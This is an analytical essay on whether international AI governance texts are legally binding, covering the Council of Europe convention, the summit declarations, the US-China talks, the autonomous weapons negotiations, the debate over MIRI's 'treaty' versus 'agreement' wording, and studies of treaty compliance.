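China faces a further obstacle because it did not take part in the drafting. It could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and the existing parties would have to agree unanimously, according to a treaty office note (Council of Europe, 2025).

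The Council of Europe's AI convention has some legal effects even before it enters into force. Signatories must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose until they make clear that they do not intend to become parties. Governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration have no such duty. The convention's clauses on signature, ratification and entry into force have also applied since its adoption, because states need them to join the convention and bring it into force. Until it enters into force, however, no state has a legal claim against another for failing to carry out the convention's main promises, as is also true of a non-binding agreement.

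The larger difference is that the convention can become binding without further negotiation, whereas more endorsements would not make the Bletchley Declaration binding. Four more ratifications would bring the convention into force for the states that had ratified it.

### Recommendations from international organisations

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 as a recommendation, which does not legally bind members. Under the OECD's founding treaty, its governing council could instead have adopted them as a decision, which normally does. The principles say that governments and developers should make AI systems transparent, secure and respectful of human rights, and they include advice for governments on matters such as research funding and training workers.

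Non-binding agreements have influenced law most visibly through the definition of an AI system. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the Council of Europe's drafters adopted it almost word for word in Article 2 of their convention. The EU's AI Act uses a very similar one. Negotiators who had already accepted the wording in a non-binding text had less to argue about when drafting a treaty.

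UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. It covers more topics than the OECD's, including the environment, culture and gender, and it provides that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO asks its members to apply it "on a voluntary basis". The United States was not a member when the Recommendation was adopted.

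UNESCO members do have a small legal duty regarding the text. The agency's constitution, which is a treaty, requires them to submit every recommendation to their competent authorities within a year. A government could therefore lawfully reject the whole recommendation, but it would breach the constitution if it never submitted the text to the responsible ministries or legislature.

### The summit declarations

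Britain held the first of a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. They resolved to identify shared risks and develop policies in response, while recognising that their approaches might differ. The declaration does not mention its legal status, but it is almost certainly non-binding, because it has no provision for ratification, entry into force or disputes, and its verbs describe attitudes and plans.

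At Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a shorter declaration on AI safety, innovation and inclusion, with an attached statement of intent on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a broader statement that covered the most dangerous capabilities in more detail. The ministers also said they intended to determine at what point a model's risks become severe. China had endorsed the Bletchley text but joined neither Seoul text.

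France broadened the agenda at the Paris summit in February 2025. About sixty countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that focused on access, jobs and energy use. The United States and the United Kingdom declined, and the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. The statement was not legally binding, so both countries were objecting to being associated with its content.

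The United States did endorse the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, as did China and the United Kingdom. Eighty-eight countries and organisations had joined when India published it. The declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI and presents its cooperative projects as voluntary. It has the most participants of the four but is no more legally binding than the first.

### The General Assembly's resolutions

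In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, proposed by the United States. It encourages states to make non-military AI systems safe and trustworthy. In July 2024, the Assembly adopted a second, proposed by China, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both passed without a vote. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can generally only make recommendations to states, so even a unanimous resolution does not oblige a government to regulate AI.

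The General Assembly has more power within the United Nations itself. In August 2025, it passed a resolution creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 expert members summarise research without prescribing policy. At the dialogue, governments and others compare their approaches. The resolution scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

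The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The United States could not block the panel alone, because setting up a UN body needs only a majority, but it could have declined to join a treaty. The panel's reports will not bind any state, including those that voted for it.

### Military AI and nuclear weapons

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Under the declaration, armed forces "should" review new AI weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The State Department described these measures as non-legally binding guidelines.

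The February version also provided that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out. When President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

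The leaders did not sign a joint document. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the two accounts matched, which is good evidence that the leaders agreed on the principle. However, they affirmed a need without accepting a legal duty. The statement also does not settle practical questions, such as whether an AI system may assess a warning of attack or recommend a response, as long as a person gives the final order.

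### The American and Chinese dialogue

In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promised another exchange by November. China listed the talks and the incident channel among eight points the two sides had agreed on.

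The US and Chinese governments use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use his term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Chinese foreign ministry was more reserved, saying that it attached importance to the American position and respected "the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Its spokesman Guo Jiakun then referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

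"Super intelligence" (SI) usually means AI far more capable than people, but the American government now uses it for AI in general. The difference is harmless for now, but it would matter in a binding text. If a treaty required each side to report "SI incidents" without defining the term, one government could argue that an accident with an ordinary system did not count.

The US and China's September announcements have none of the features of a treaty. The two governments published separate accounts, promised to talk, and agreed to create an AI incident channel, but had not yet written its rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, pointed out that each government would first need a way to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before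 one warns the other. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still telling an American audience that the countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told an interviewer the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If both governments meant this, it would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which affirmed human control only over the use of nuclear weapons and otherwise called for military AI to be developed prudently and responsibly.

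The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. An oral agreement could bind them, but one minister's description in a television interview is weak evidence of what the other side intended. Bessent also referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" ones, so it is unclear whether the agreement would cover routine decisions such as a drone operator's.

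Trump, Xi and President Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. It reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) does not mention AI among the declaration's contents, although Trump said separately that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

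### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after a human activates it, without anyone approving each strike. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so an army that uses one must still distinguish civilians from combatants. States disagree about whether to add specific rules and whether those rules should be legally binding.

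Diplomats use the contested phrase "legally binding instrument" because it covers both a new protocol and a free-standing treaty, and because "instrument" alone also covers a non-binding text. Governments that disagree about whether a text should be binding can therefore all support work on an "instrument". Before the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, a group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible text without deciding its legal nature, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

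Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the conference to open negotiations on a binding text. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block the plan.

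The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

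However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate for a legally binding instrument". It noted that 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee in October for a call to negotiate an instrument. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict all others.

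Both reactions are reasonable. Governments that had only been discussing the subject must now produce a text, and agreed wording would be useful whatever its legal form. But governments that oppose binding rules conceded very little, because they can object again in 2028.

A government may block a protocol even though the protocol could bind it only with its consent. One likely reason is that a treaty with many parties can make a weapon disreputable and may in time contribute to customary international law. States that want a ban could also negotiate somewhere that does not require consensus, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after disappointing talks under the same convention. Both resulting treaties have more than 100 parties, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined neither.

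### Promises by companies

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The original 16 included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining which risks from its most advanced models it would consider intolerable and how it would keep the risks below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do this.

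That last promise is stricter than anything governments accepted in the Seoul Declaration. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, but no government became a party to them, and the text describes them as voluntary. Each company also sets its own thresholds. If a company broke its promise, no state would have a claim against another under international law. A regulator or customer might have a claim under domestic law, for example if the company had misled the public about what it was doing, depending on the country and the facts.

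The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a domestic arrangement that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It deals with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). No foreign government took part, so the accord cannot be a treaty or a non-binding agreement between states.

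Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). As that phrase implies, the accord is not legally binding, and his signature does not change that. He also said he would appoint someone to oversee it. That person could press a company to keep its commitments, but would need a statute or a contract to compel it to do so.

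## How has the word "treaty" confused the debate about AI?

A listener in Washington may take "AI treaty" to mean an agreement that needs 67 Senate votes, while a diplomat elsewhere takes it to mean a binding agreement between governments. In 2025, people who work on AI safety argued online about which word campaigners should use. The disagreement was almost entirely about wording, since most of them wanted roughly the same limits on AI.

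### The argument of 2025

The discussion of the word began when an AI safety researcher, who called himself a total non-expert in the subject, advised people to say "international agreement" unless they specifically meant a treaty. He had noticed many people proposing treaties to monitor computing power or to ban some kinds of AI. In the United States, he wrote, a treaty is a kind of international agreement that needs the Senate's approval, while Presidents can make other kinds alone. He had also heard that national security experts dislike hearing "treaty" where "international agreement" would do, and may conclude that the speaker does not know the difference.

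The claim about irritated experts is hearsay. The researcher named no expert, and when challenged he conceded that others might have better information. Another participant had heard the same thing from a colleague but presumed that both accounts came from the same source, so the two reports may not be independent.

A third participant, who had taken part in many internal conversations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reported the opposite experience. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. He wrote that MIRI had raised the subject more than a dozen times with its most authoritative national security contact, who had never reacted badly. This is one person's account of one contact. He suggested that the rumour arose because laypeople often call for treaties without knowing how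 hard they are to get approved, and that speakers who show they do know can avoid most of the problem. That seems plausible, but nobody in the exchange had surveyed officials.

A critic of the original advice objected that "treaty" has several exact meanings, and quoted the Vienna Convention's definition. The critic pointed out that an agreement Congress approves by ordinary legislation is also a treaty to other governments. The critic thought "international agreement" was more misleading, because it suggests that a sole executive agreement would be enough. If a President tried to ban AI development that way, companies would sue and the Supreme Court would probably side with them. People who lobby for an AI ban should therefore be ready to use the term "congressional-executive agreement" when an official asks what they want.

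The critic was right about the definition and probably right about the lawsuit, given that the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. But "international agreement" covers every binding route and, in ordinary English, many non-binding texts as well. The risk is that an official who hears the term will imagine the least demanding version.

Several participants also assumed that treaties are harder to leave than agreements, but in law the exit clause matters more than the name, as the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty showed. When MIRI asked people with more political experience which word to use, they said that "agreement" would win support more easily but sounds easier to back out of.

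MIRI nevertheless chose "treaty" for the draft text that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares. Participants close to MIRI gave compatible explanations. The advisers had called either word reasonable and thought "treaty" was closer to what MIRI wanted. MIRI wanted to describe what would keep people alive, rather than limit the proposal to what politicians would currently accept. Its staff also worried that they might ask for something weaker, get it, and find that it was not enough.

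MIRI had not settled on the word "treaty", and some people there preferred "international agreement". One participant expected its governance researchers, who work on nearer steps, to write of "an international agreement and, eventually, a treaty". An American could read this as an executive agreement followed by a treaty approved by the Senate, or as a declaration followed by a binding text. A Chinese or European diplomat might reasonably ask how the two steps differ, since a binding agreement is already a treaty.

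### One plan, two names

MIRI has published its plan as both a "treaty" and an "agreement". The version on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that its writers are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that they expect governments would in practice divide the contents among several treaties. In August 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI still called the group's work a "potential treaty" in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* That November, the team released a paper with a full draft text, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The version published in July 2026 kept that title (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

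Both texts would stop AI training above a fixed size and have inspectors check the use of large groups of AI chips. The table compares the provisions relevant to their legal status.

| Provision | The "treaty" | The "international agreement" |
|---|---|---|
| Main ban | Each party "shall not" develop superintelligence | Each party "does not" develop superintelligence |
| Governing council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
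| Amending the main text | Any party can block a change | The council's members can make a change if they all agree |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Leaving | Twelve months' notice, if extraordinary events have jeopardised the state's supreme interests | The same |

The most visible change is in the main ban, where "does not develop" is an odd way to write an obligation because it could just describe how the parties behave. A lawyer might doubt that a text written entirely this way was binding. But the same article requires each party to carry out "all other obligations" in the text. Each party also "agrees to ban and prohibit" training above the limit and "shall report" smaller runs that exceed a lower threshold. The text refers to its own entry into force and requires formal notice from any state that wants to leave. By the usual evidence, it is as binding as the version called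 a treaty, and both would be treaties in international law if states adopted them.

MIRI's own staff seem to read the "Agreement" as a binding treaty. Their *Summary* says that it "obliges" states to do various things, and more than once calls it "the treaty".

The texts do differ in who controls them. A small country that joined the agreement version would accept in advance any amendments the United States and China later made together, whereas under the treaty version it could veto them. A national parliament would want to know this before approving either text. But the difference has nothing to do with the names, since states could give a treaty a council of two members or an executive agreement a council of fifteen.

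One participant in the 2025 exchange thought that the contents of MIRI's proposals varied partly because treaties and international agreements are different instruments. They differ only in American procedure, and neither title determines which procedure a President would use. The terms for leaving are identical, so it would be a mistake to prefer the agreement because it sounds easier to abandon.

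### "Binding" and "approved by the Senate"

One participant in the exchange doubted that anyone could predict which word would be politically safer. He recalled that Republicans' main complaint about the Iran nuclear deal was that it should have been a treaty. He thought that argument would sound very odd in 2025.

In March 2015, during negotiations with Iran, 47 Republican senators published a letter to Iran's leaders explaining how the United States approves agreements. They added that "anything not approved by Congress is a mere executive agreement." The word "mere" is misleading, because an executive agreement binds the United States internationally as firmly as a Senate treaty does. The deal that followed was non-binding, so it was not even an executive agreement, and a favourable vote in Congress would not have changed that. The senators objected to the lack of a vote, but the lack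 of any legal obligation was a separate and arguably larger problem for anyone who wanted the deal to last.

John Kerry's remark that year that "you can't pass a treaty anymore" also concerned Senate treaties, so it isn't evidence that the United States has lost the ability to make binding agreements.

The same confusion leads people to dismiss AI limits because "a treaty needs 67 senators". A Senate treaty does need 67 votes if every senator votes, but other binding agreements can pass the Senate with fewer, as NAFTA did with 61. An advocate who replies that only 51 senators are needed overlooks the 60 votes it normally takes to end debate and the need for approval by the House of Representatives.

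The 67 Senate votes needed to approve a treaty are probably the wrong starting point for a limit on private AI developers, because both houses would have to pass a statute even if the Senate had already approved one. Congress could approve the agreement and create the licensing system in one Act, which would need a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate. Getting those votes would still be very difficult because the Act would regulate a powerful industry, and calling the agreement something other than a treaty would not change that.

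### "Binding" and "enforced"

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which governments began signing in September 2024, is legally binding, but it has no penalties, and no party can force another into court under it. Press coverage often treated legal force and enforcement as the same thing. Computing's *UK signs AI agreement with EU and USA* called the convention "both legally binding and cross-region" and said that other recent texts, including the Bletchley Declaration and the EU's AI Act, were "either not legally enforceable or only apply in one region". A reader would naturally conclude from this comparison that someone can enforce the convention.

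Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* quotes lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird, who found "no strict enforcement criteria" in the Council of Europe's convention and concluded that its effect could be limited. That is a fair criticism, but a treaty can be binding without strict enforcement criteria. The quotation marks around "binding" in the headline might lead a reader to think the convention is not binding, but they may simply show that the word is the Council of Europe's, which had been advertising the convention as legally binding.

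People who assume that a binding agreement must also be an enforced one misjudge AI proposals. Some conclude that a binding limit on AI is impossible because there is no world police force to impose it, though states have made thousands of treaties without one. Others expect a binding limit to come with inspections and penalties, though for a limit on AI training these may be harder to obtain than the legal obligation.

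GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI* contained a related mistake. It reported the view of Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, that the convention "isn't especially binding" because it "requires parties to opt in". Taken literally, this would mean that no treaty is especially binding, because states normally have to consent to a treaty before it binds them.

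Reiners may have meant something more sensible, that the convention is less demanding because it lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. GZERO Media added that Britain and the United States had lobbied for the opt-in because they wanted a lighter approach, which sounds like a reference to that clause. If so, the summary left out the part about companies. Computer Weekly then repeated the shorter version, that the "opt-in nature of the treaty" makes it not especially binding. Anyone who took this at face value would think that an AI treaty has to bind unwilling countries to count as binding, and would have good reason to consider one impossible.

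### "Binding" and "in force"

When the Council of Europe announced the convention's adoption, it called the text the "first-ever international legally binding treaty" of its kind. To an international lawyer, "legally binding treaty" is redundant because treaties are binding by definition. Press officers presumably add "legally binding" because many readers do not take "treaty" to mean a legal obligation.

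The word "binding" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either that states designed a text to bind them or that the text binds them now. So far the convention is binding only in the first sense. The Law Society of Ireland's *First binding international treaty on use of AI* (2024) got this right, calling the convention "the first binding international treaty on AI" and then immediately explaining that countries still had to sign and ratify it. A hurried reader could still miss the distinction.

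Other sources confused signing a treaty with being bound by it. CADE's *Council of Europe adopts first-ever international treaty on AI* says the convention "will be legally binding for signatory states", but signing alone does not bind a state. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that governments had "signed a legally binding treaty that regulates artificial intelligence", though two years later the treaty still did not regulate anything.

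*Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the legal journal eucrim, avoided the problem by using the technical terms. It said that a "legally-binding instrument" had been "opened for signature", and that "each Party" is obliged to adopt measures. This is accurate because only a state bound by a treaty in force is a party to it, but most newspaper readers would need that explained.

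This confusion can make binding AI agreements look easier or harder to reach than they are. An optimist may count the convention's 21 signatories as already bound by it, when only the European Union has ratified it. A pessimist may notice that the convention binds nobody and group it with the Bletchley Declaration, although the convention, unlike the declaration, can still enter into force.

### "Treaty" as a word for any ambitious deal

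Campaigners often use "treaty" to show how ambitious their demands are, without a particular legal form in mind. Before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the headline of the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* said Trump and Xi "need to build an AI treaty", while the article asked Trump to secure "a strong international agreement". An editor may have written the headline, and few readers would have noticed the difference. The talks and incident channel that came out of the visit might satisfy someone who had wanted a deal, but they are not a treaty.

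Rufo Guerreschi runs the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. He wants Trump and Xi to lead a "bold global AI treaty", and argues that, given how little time there is, "it is all in the hands of two men". That is a reasonable view of who could start negotiations, but whether a treaty took effect would also depend on Congress, China's Standing Committee and every other country that would have to join. Two presidents can quickly agree on a non-binding declaration, but the restrictions that campaigners want on private companies would take much longer. Calling both a "treaty" makes it seem that the restrictions could be achieved as quickly as the declaration.

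Some advocates use the word "treaty" accurately. Lord Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* asks Britain to help lead international work on a moratorium and cites its part in four earlier treaties, on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and the arms trade. All four are binding. The landmine and arms trade treaties are weaker models, however, because the United States never became a party to either, and a moratorium without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

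Others avoid the problem by describing what they want governments to do. A guest commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then build "a coalition of states agreeing to prohibit it globally". Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, writes that governments "need to act now to prohibit superintelligence". Each government could start doing so under its own law without waiting for a treaty, although it might hesitate to act alone. However, neither phrase makes clear whether the countries would have any obligations to one another.

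Switching between "agreement" and "treaty" is harmless when the context is clear. *Treaty-Following AI*, a work of legal scholarship, uses "advanced AI agreements" and "such AI treaties" in the same sentence for the same binding texts.

### Choosing a word

The best argument for "treaty" is that the public understands it well enough. Most people have heard of nuclear treaties and take the word to mean a serious promise between governments. "Treaty" is also the correct term in international law for what MIRI and many other campaigners propose. Asking for a treaty makes it harder for a government to offer a communiqué and claim to have met the demand.

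The main disadvantage of the word "treaty" is confined to the United States, but American participation matters most, along with China's. An American official may assume that a "treaty" needs 67 votes in the Senate and dismiss the proposal for that reason. "International agreement" avoids this problem. The State Department uses the term to mean a binding text, but outside the government it can mean almost anything two leaders have agreed to.

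On balance, "treaty" is the better word for the public and foreign governments, while "binding international agreement" is better in Washington. One participant in the 2025 exchange suggested that MIRI could occasionally write "or other international agreement" after "treaty". That would reassure Americans but might also invite a non-binding substitute, so it would be better to include the word "binding", as in "a treaty or other binding agreement". Naming the domestic step would help even more, for instance by asking for an agreement that Congress approves together with a licensing law.

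| What the speaker means | Words that say it |
|---|---|
| Any text that governments agree on | "An international instrument, binding or not" |
| A text that binds under international law, however each country approves it | "A treaty in international law" or "a legally binding agreement between states" |
| An agreement that two thirds of the senators present must approve | "A Senate treaty" |
| A binding agreement that Congress authorises or approves by ordinary legislation | "A congressional-executive agreement" |
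| A binding agreement that the President makes on his own constitutional authority | "A sole executive agreement" |
| A shared plan with no legal duty to carry it out | "A non-binding declaration" or "a political commitment" |
| A treaty that does not yet bind anyone | "A treaty that is not yet in force" |
| A binding limit that outsiders can check | "A treaty with inspections" |
| A rule that AI companies must obey | "A national law", or "a treaty that requires each country to pass one" |
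| A goal whose legal form is still open | "An international limit on AI training, in a legal form to be decided" |

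## Do states keep binding agreements better than non-binding ones?

Campaigners who ask for an AI treaty rather than a declaration usually expect governments to keep a treaty better, and the evidence partly supports them. States keep most of their treaties, but they also choose which promises to make binding, and tend to choose ones they already intend to keep. A good record of compliance may therefore reflect that choice rather than any effect of the law.

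Compliance also depends on how much a state promises. A government that agrees only to attend an annual meeting will probably keep its promise. One that promises to halve its emissions but cuts them by a third has broken its promise, even though it has done far more. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued in 1996 that states may comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway.

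### A test case from the IMF

One long-running attempt to separate the effect of a binding commitment from a government's choice to make it uses evidence from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. A government that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises to let people obtain foreign currency for ordinary payments abroad, such as import bills and interest on loans. Members can instead keep older restrictions under transitional rules that have no deadline, but a government that accepts the article cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. Researchers can therefore compare members that made this commitment with members that did not.

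Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared governments that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement with those that had not, using about 3,100 yearly observations from 133 countries. She controlled for economic conditions such as growth, the balance of payments and swings in trade prices. One year after its last restrictions, a government outside Article VIII had an estimated 87 per cent chance of restricting payments, compared with 69 per cent for an otherwise identical government that had accepted it. This gap of 18 percentage points grew to about 27 after two years and almost disappeared after six. By then few governments were likely to restore restrictions anyway, since even without the commitment the chance was only about 6 per cent five years after lifting them.

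The IMF rarely punishes violators, so Simmons looked for another reason why governments comply. She argues that a government that breaks a public legal promise damages its reputation with investors and traders, who can take their business elsewhere. Governments with a strong rule of law at home complied more. Governments in general broke the rule more often when their neighbours were also breaking it, since doing so would hurt their reputation less by comparison. Governments that borrowed from the IMF tended to have more restrictions, which suggests that the IMF's leverage was not what made governments comply.

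In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) compared this kind of evidence to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Any difference in health between the two groups would then reflect who chose the drug as well as what it did. The IMF generally urges countries to accept Article VIII after they have lifted their restrictions on payments. In von Stein's data, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the four years before they signed. Even long before signing, these countries had restricted payments less than those that never signed.

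Simmons controlled for measurable differences between countries. But a government's commitment to open markets is hard to measure, and it could make the government both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein's model therefore estimates the correlation between the unmeasured influences on signing and the unmeasured influences on restricting payments. If that correlation is negative, an ordinary regression overstates how much the treaty restrains governments. Among signatories, she estimated it at −0.53. After she corrected for it, the treaty commitment lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a government lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on.

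Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that mean to comply and hold them to their promise when circumstances change. They also found technical faults in von Stein's model and showed that most of the gap between the two sets of results came from choices other than her correction for hidden causes, such as how each model handled the passage of time. When they ran her model with and without that correction, the estimated first-year effect fell only from 13.7 to 9.8 points.

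Simmons and Hopkins then matched countries that signed with non-signatories that had similar economies and the same average record of restrictions over the previous four years. In the year after signing, the signatories were about 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 4 to 43 points. Matching also cannot remove unmeasured differences between countries. They tried to reduce that problem by including signs of a government's political will, such as whether it had opened its economy to foreign capital.

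The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an effect of the treaty. If a government lifts its currency controls because it wants to sign, von Stein treats the change as a reason for signing, while Simmons and Hopkins would count it as an effect of the treaty. Both sides found that the treaty had some effect soon after a government lifted its restrictions, when it is most tempted to reimpose them, which modestly supports binding commitments. But the governments outside Article VIII had not made the same promise in a non-binding form, so these findings cannot show whether a declaration would have worked as well.

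### Treaties compared with no treaty

For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected 224 studies of treaties on many subjects and combined the results of the 82 with the strongest methods. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the project took ten years and that his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases to find the studies.

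Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Hoffman and colleagues found that, of the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms had the potential to make other treaties work better, including those on the environment and human rights. They also found that successful treaties seemed to work more by changing what governments and others regard as normal than through slower legal processes.

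This is discouraging for a limit on AI training, which would fall under neither trade nor finance. It is also a reason to seek penalties as well as binding force. But states may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply, so the apparent benefit of enforcement could be partly a selection effect. An average across many treaties can also hide individual successes.

These studies compare having a treaty with not having one. If a human rights treaty has no measurable effect, a declaration on the same subject might have done better, worse or the same. Anyone who cites the study in favor of declarations would need separate evidence that declarations do better.

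### Binding and non-binding agreements compared directly

Köppel and Sprinz (2019), in *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, compared 15 binding and 9 non-binding agreements on pollution in European rivers that flow from one country into another. These are hard cases because the upstream country pays for the clean-up while the downstream country gets much of the benefit. They measured how much oxygen microbes use up while breaking down waste in the water. This amount rises when a country discharges untreated sewage. They tracked the same stretches of river from 1990 to 2007, so permanent differences between rivers could not explain the result.

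Binding agreements were associated with cleaner water, while non-binding ones had no detectable effect. On the usual reading of the logarithmic scale, the pollution measure was roughly a quarter lower with a binding agreement. Agreements that were binding, precise and backed by monitoring or a way to settle disputes did best. Non-binding agreements with the same features showed no clear effect, but the sample included only nine non-binding agreements, so a small benefit would have been easy to miss.

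Von Stein's objection applies here too. A government that has decided to pay for sewage works may be more willing to sign a treaty, and comparing a river with its own past does not control for that decision. When Köppel and Sprinz also accounted for new treatment plants, binding agreements in general still had an advantage, but the precise and well-monitored ones appeared to make the water worse. Köppel and Sprinz attribute this to missing data, since they lost nearly half of the observations in this test.

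Earlier research on environmental agreements found mixed results. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff argued in 1998 that non-binding commitments had changed behaviour more effectively than treaties. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young found in 2011 that states complied at most slightly better with binding rules, and that non-binding rules did more to solve the underlying problem. One possible explanation is that governments promise more when they cannot be sued for falling short. Köppel and Sprinz suggest another explanation, that they measured the state of the water, while earlier researchers often measured what governments did.

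Non-binding texts can also have very little effect. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers from countries that badly needed them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that, four years later, most people interviewed in four high-income countries said the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. A binding code might have done no better, because these countries still wanted to recruit health workers from abroad.

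Making a promise binding probably makes a government somewhat more likely to keep it, if the government already has some interest in doing so. Nobody has measured this effect for anything close to a limit on AI, and it could be small.

### Five promises on weapons, rights and the ozone layer

Individual cases cannot measure the effect of binding form, but they can show why promises of either kind succeed or fail.

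| Promise | Form | How others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972: never make or keep biological weapons | Treaty | No inspections; a state could complain to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975: respect borders and human rights, and announce large military exercises | Non-binding | Review meetings; private monitoring groups | States announced most exercises, but communist governments jailed the monitors |
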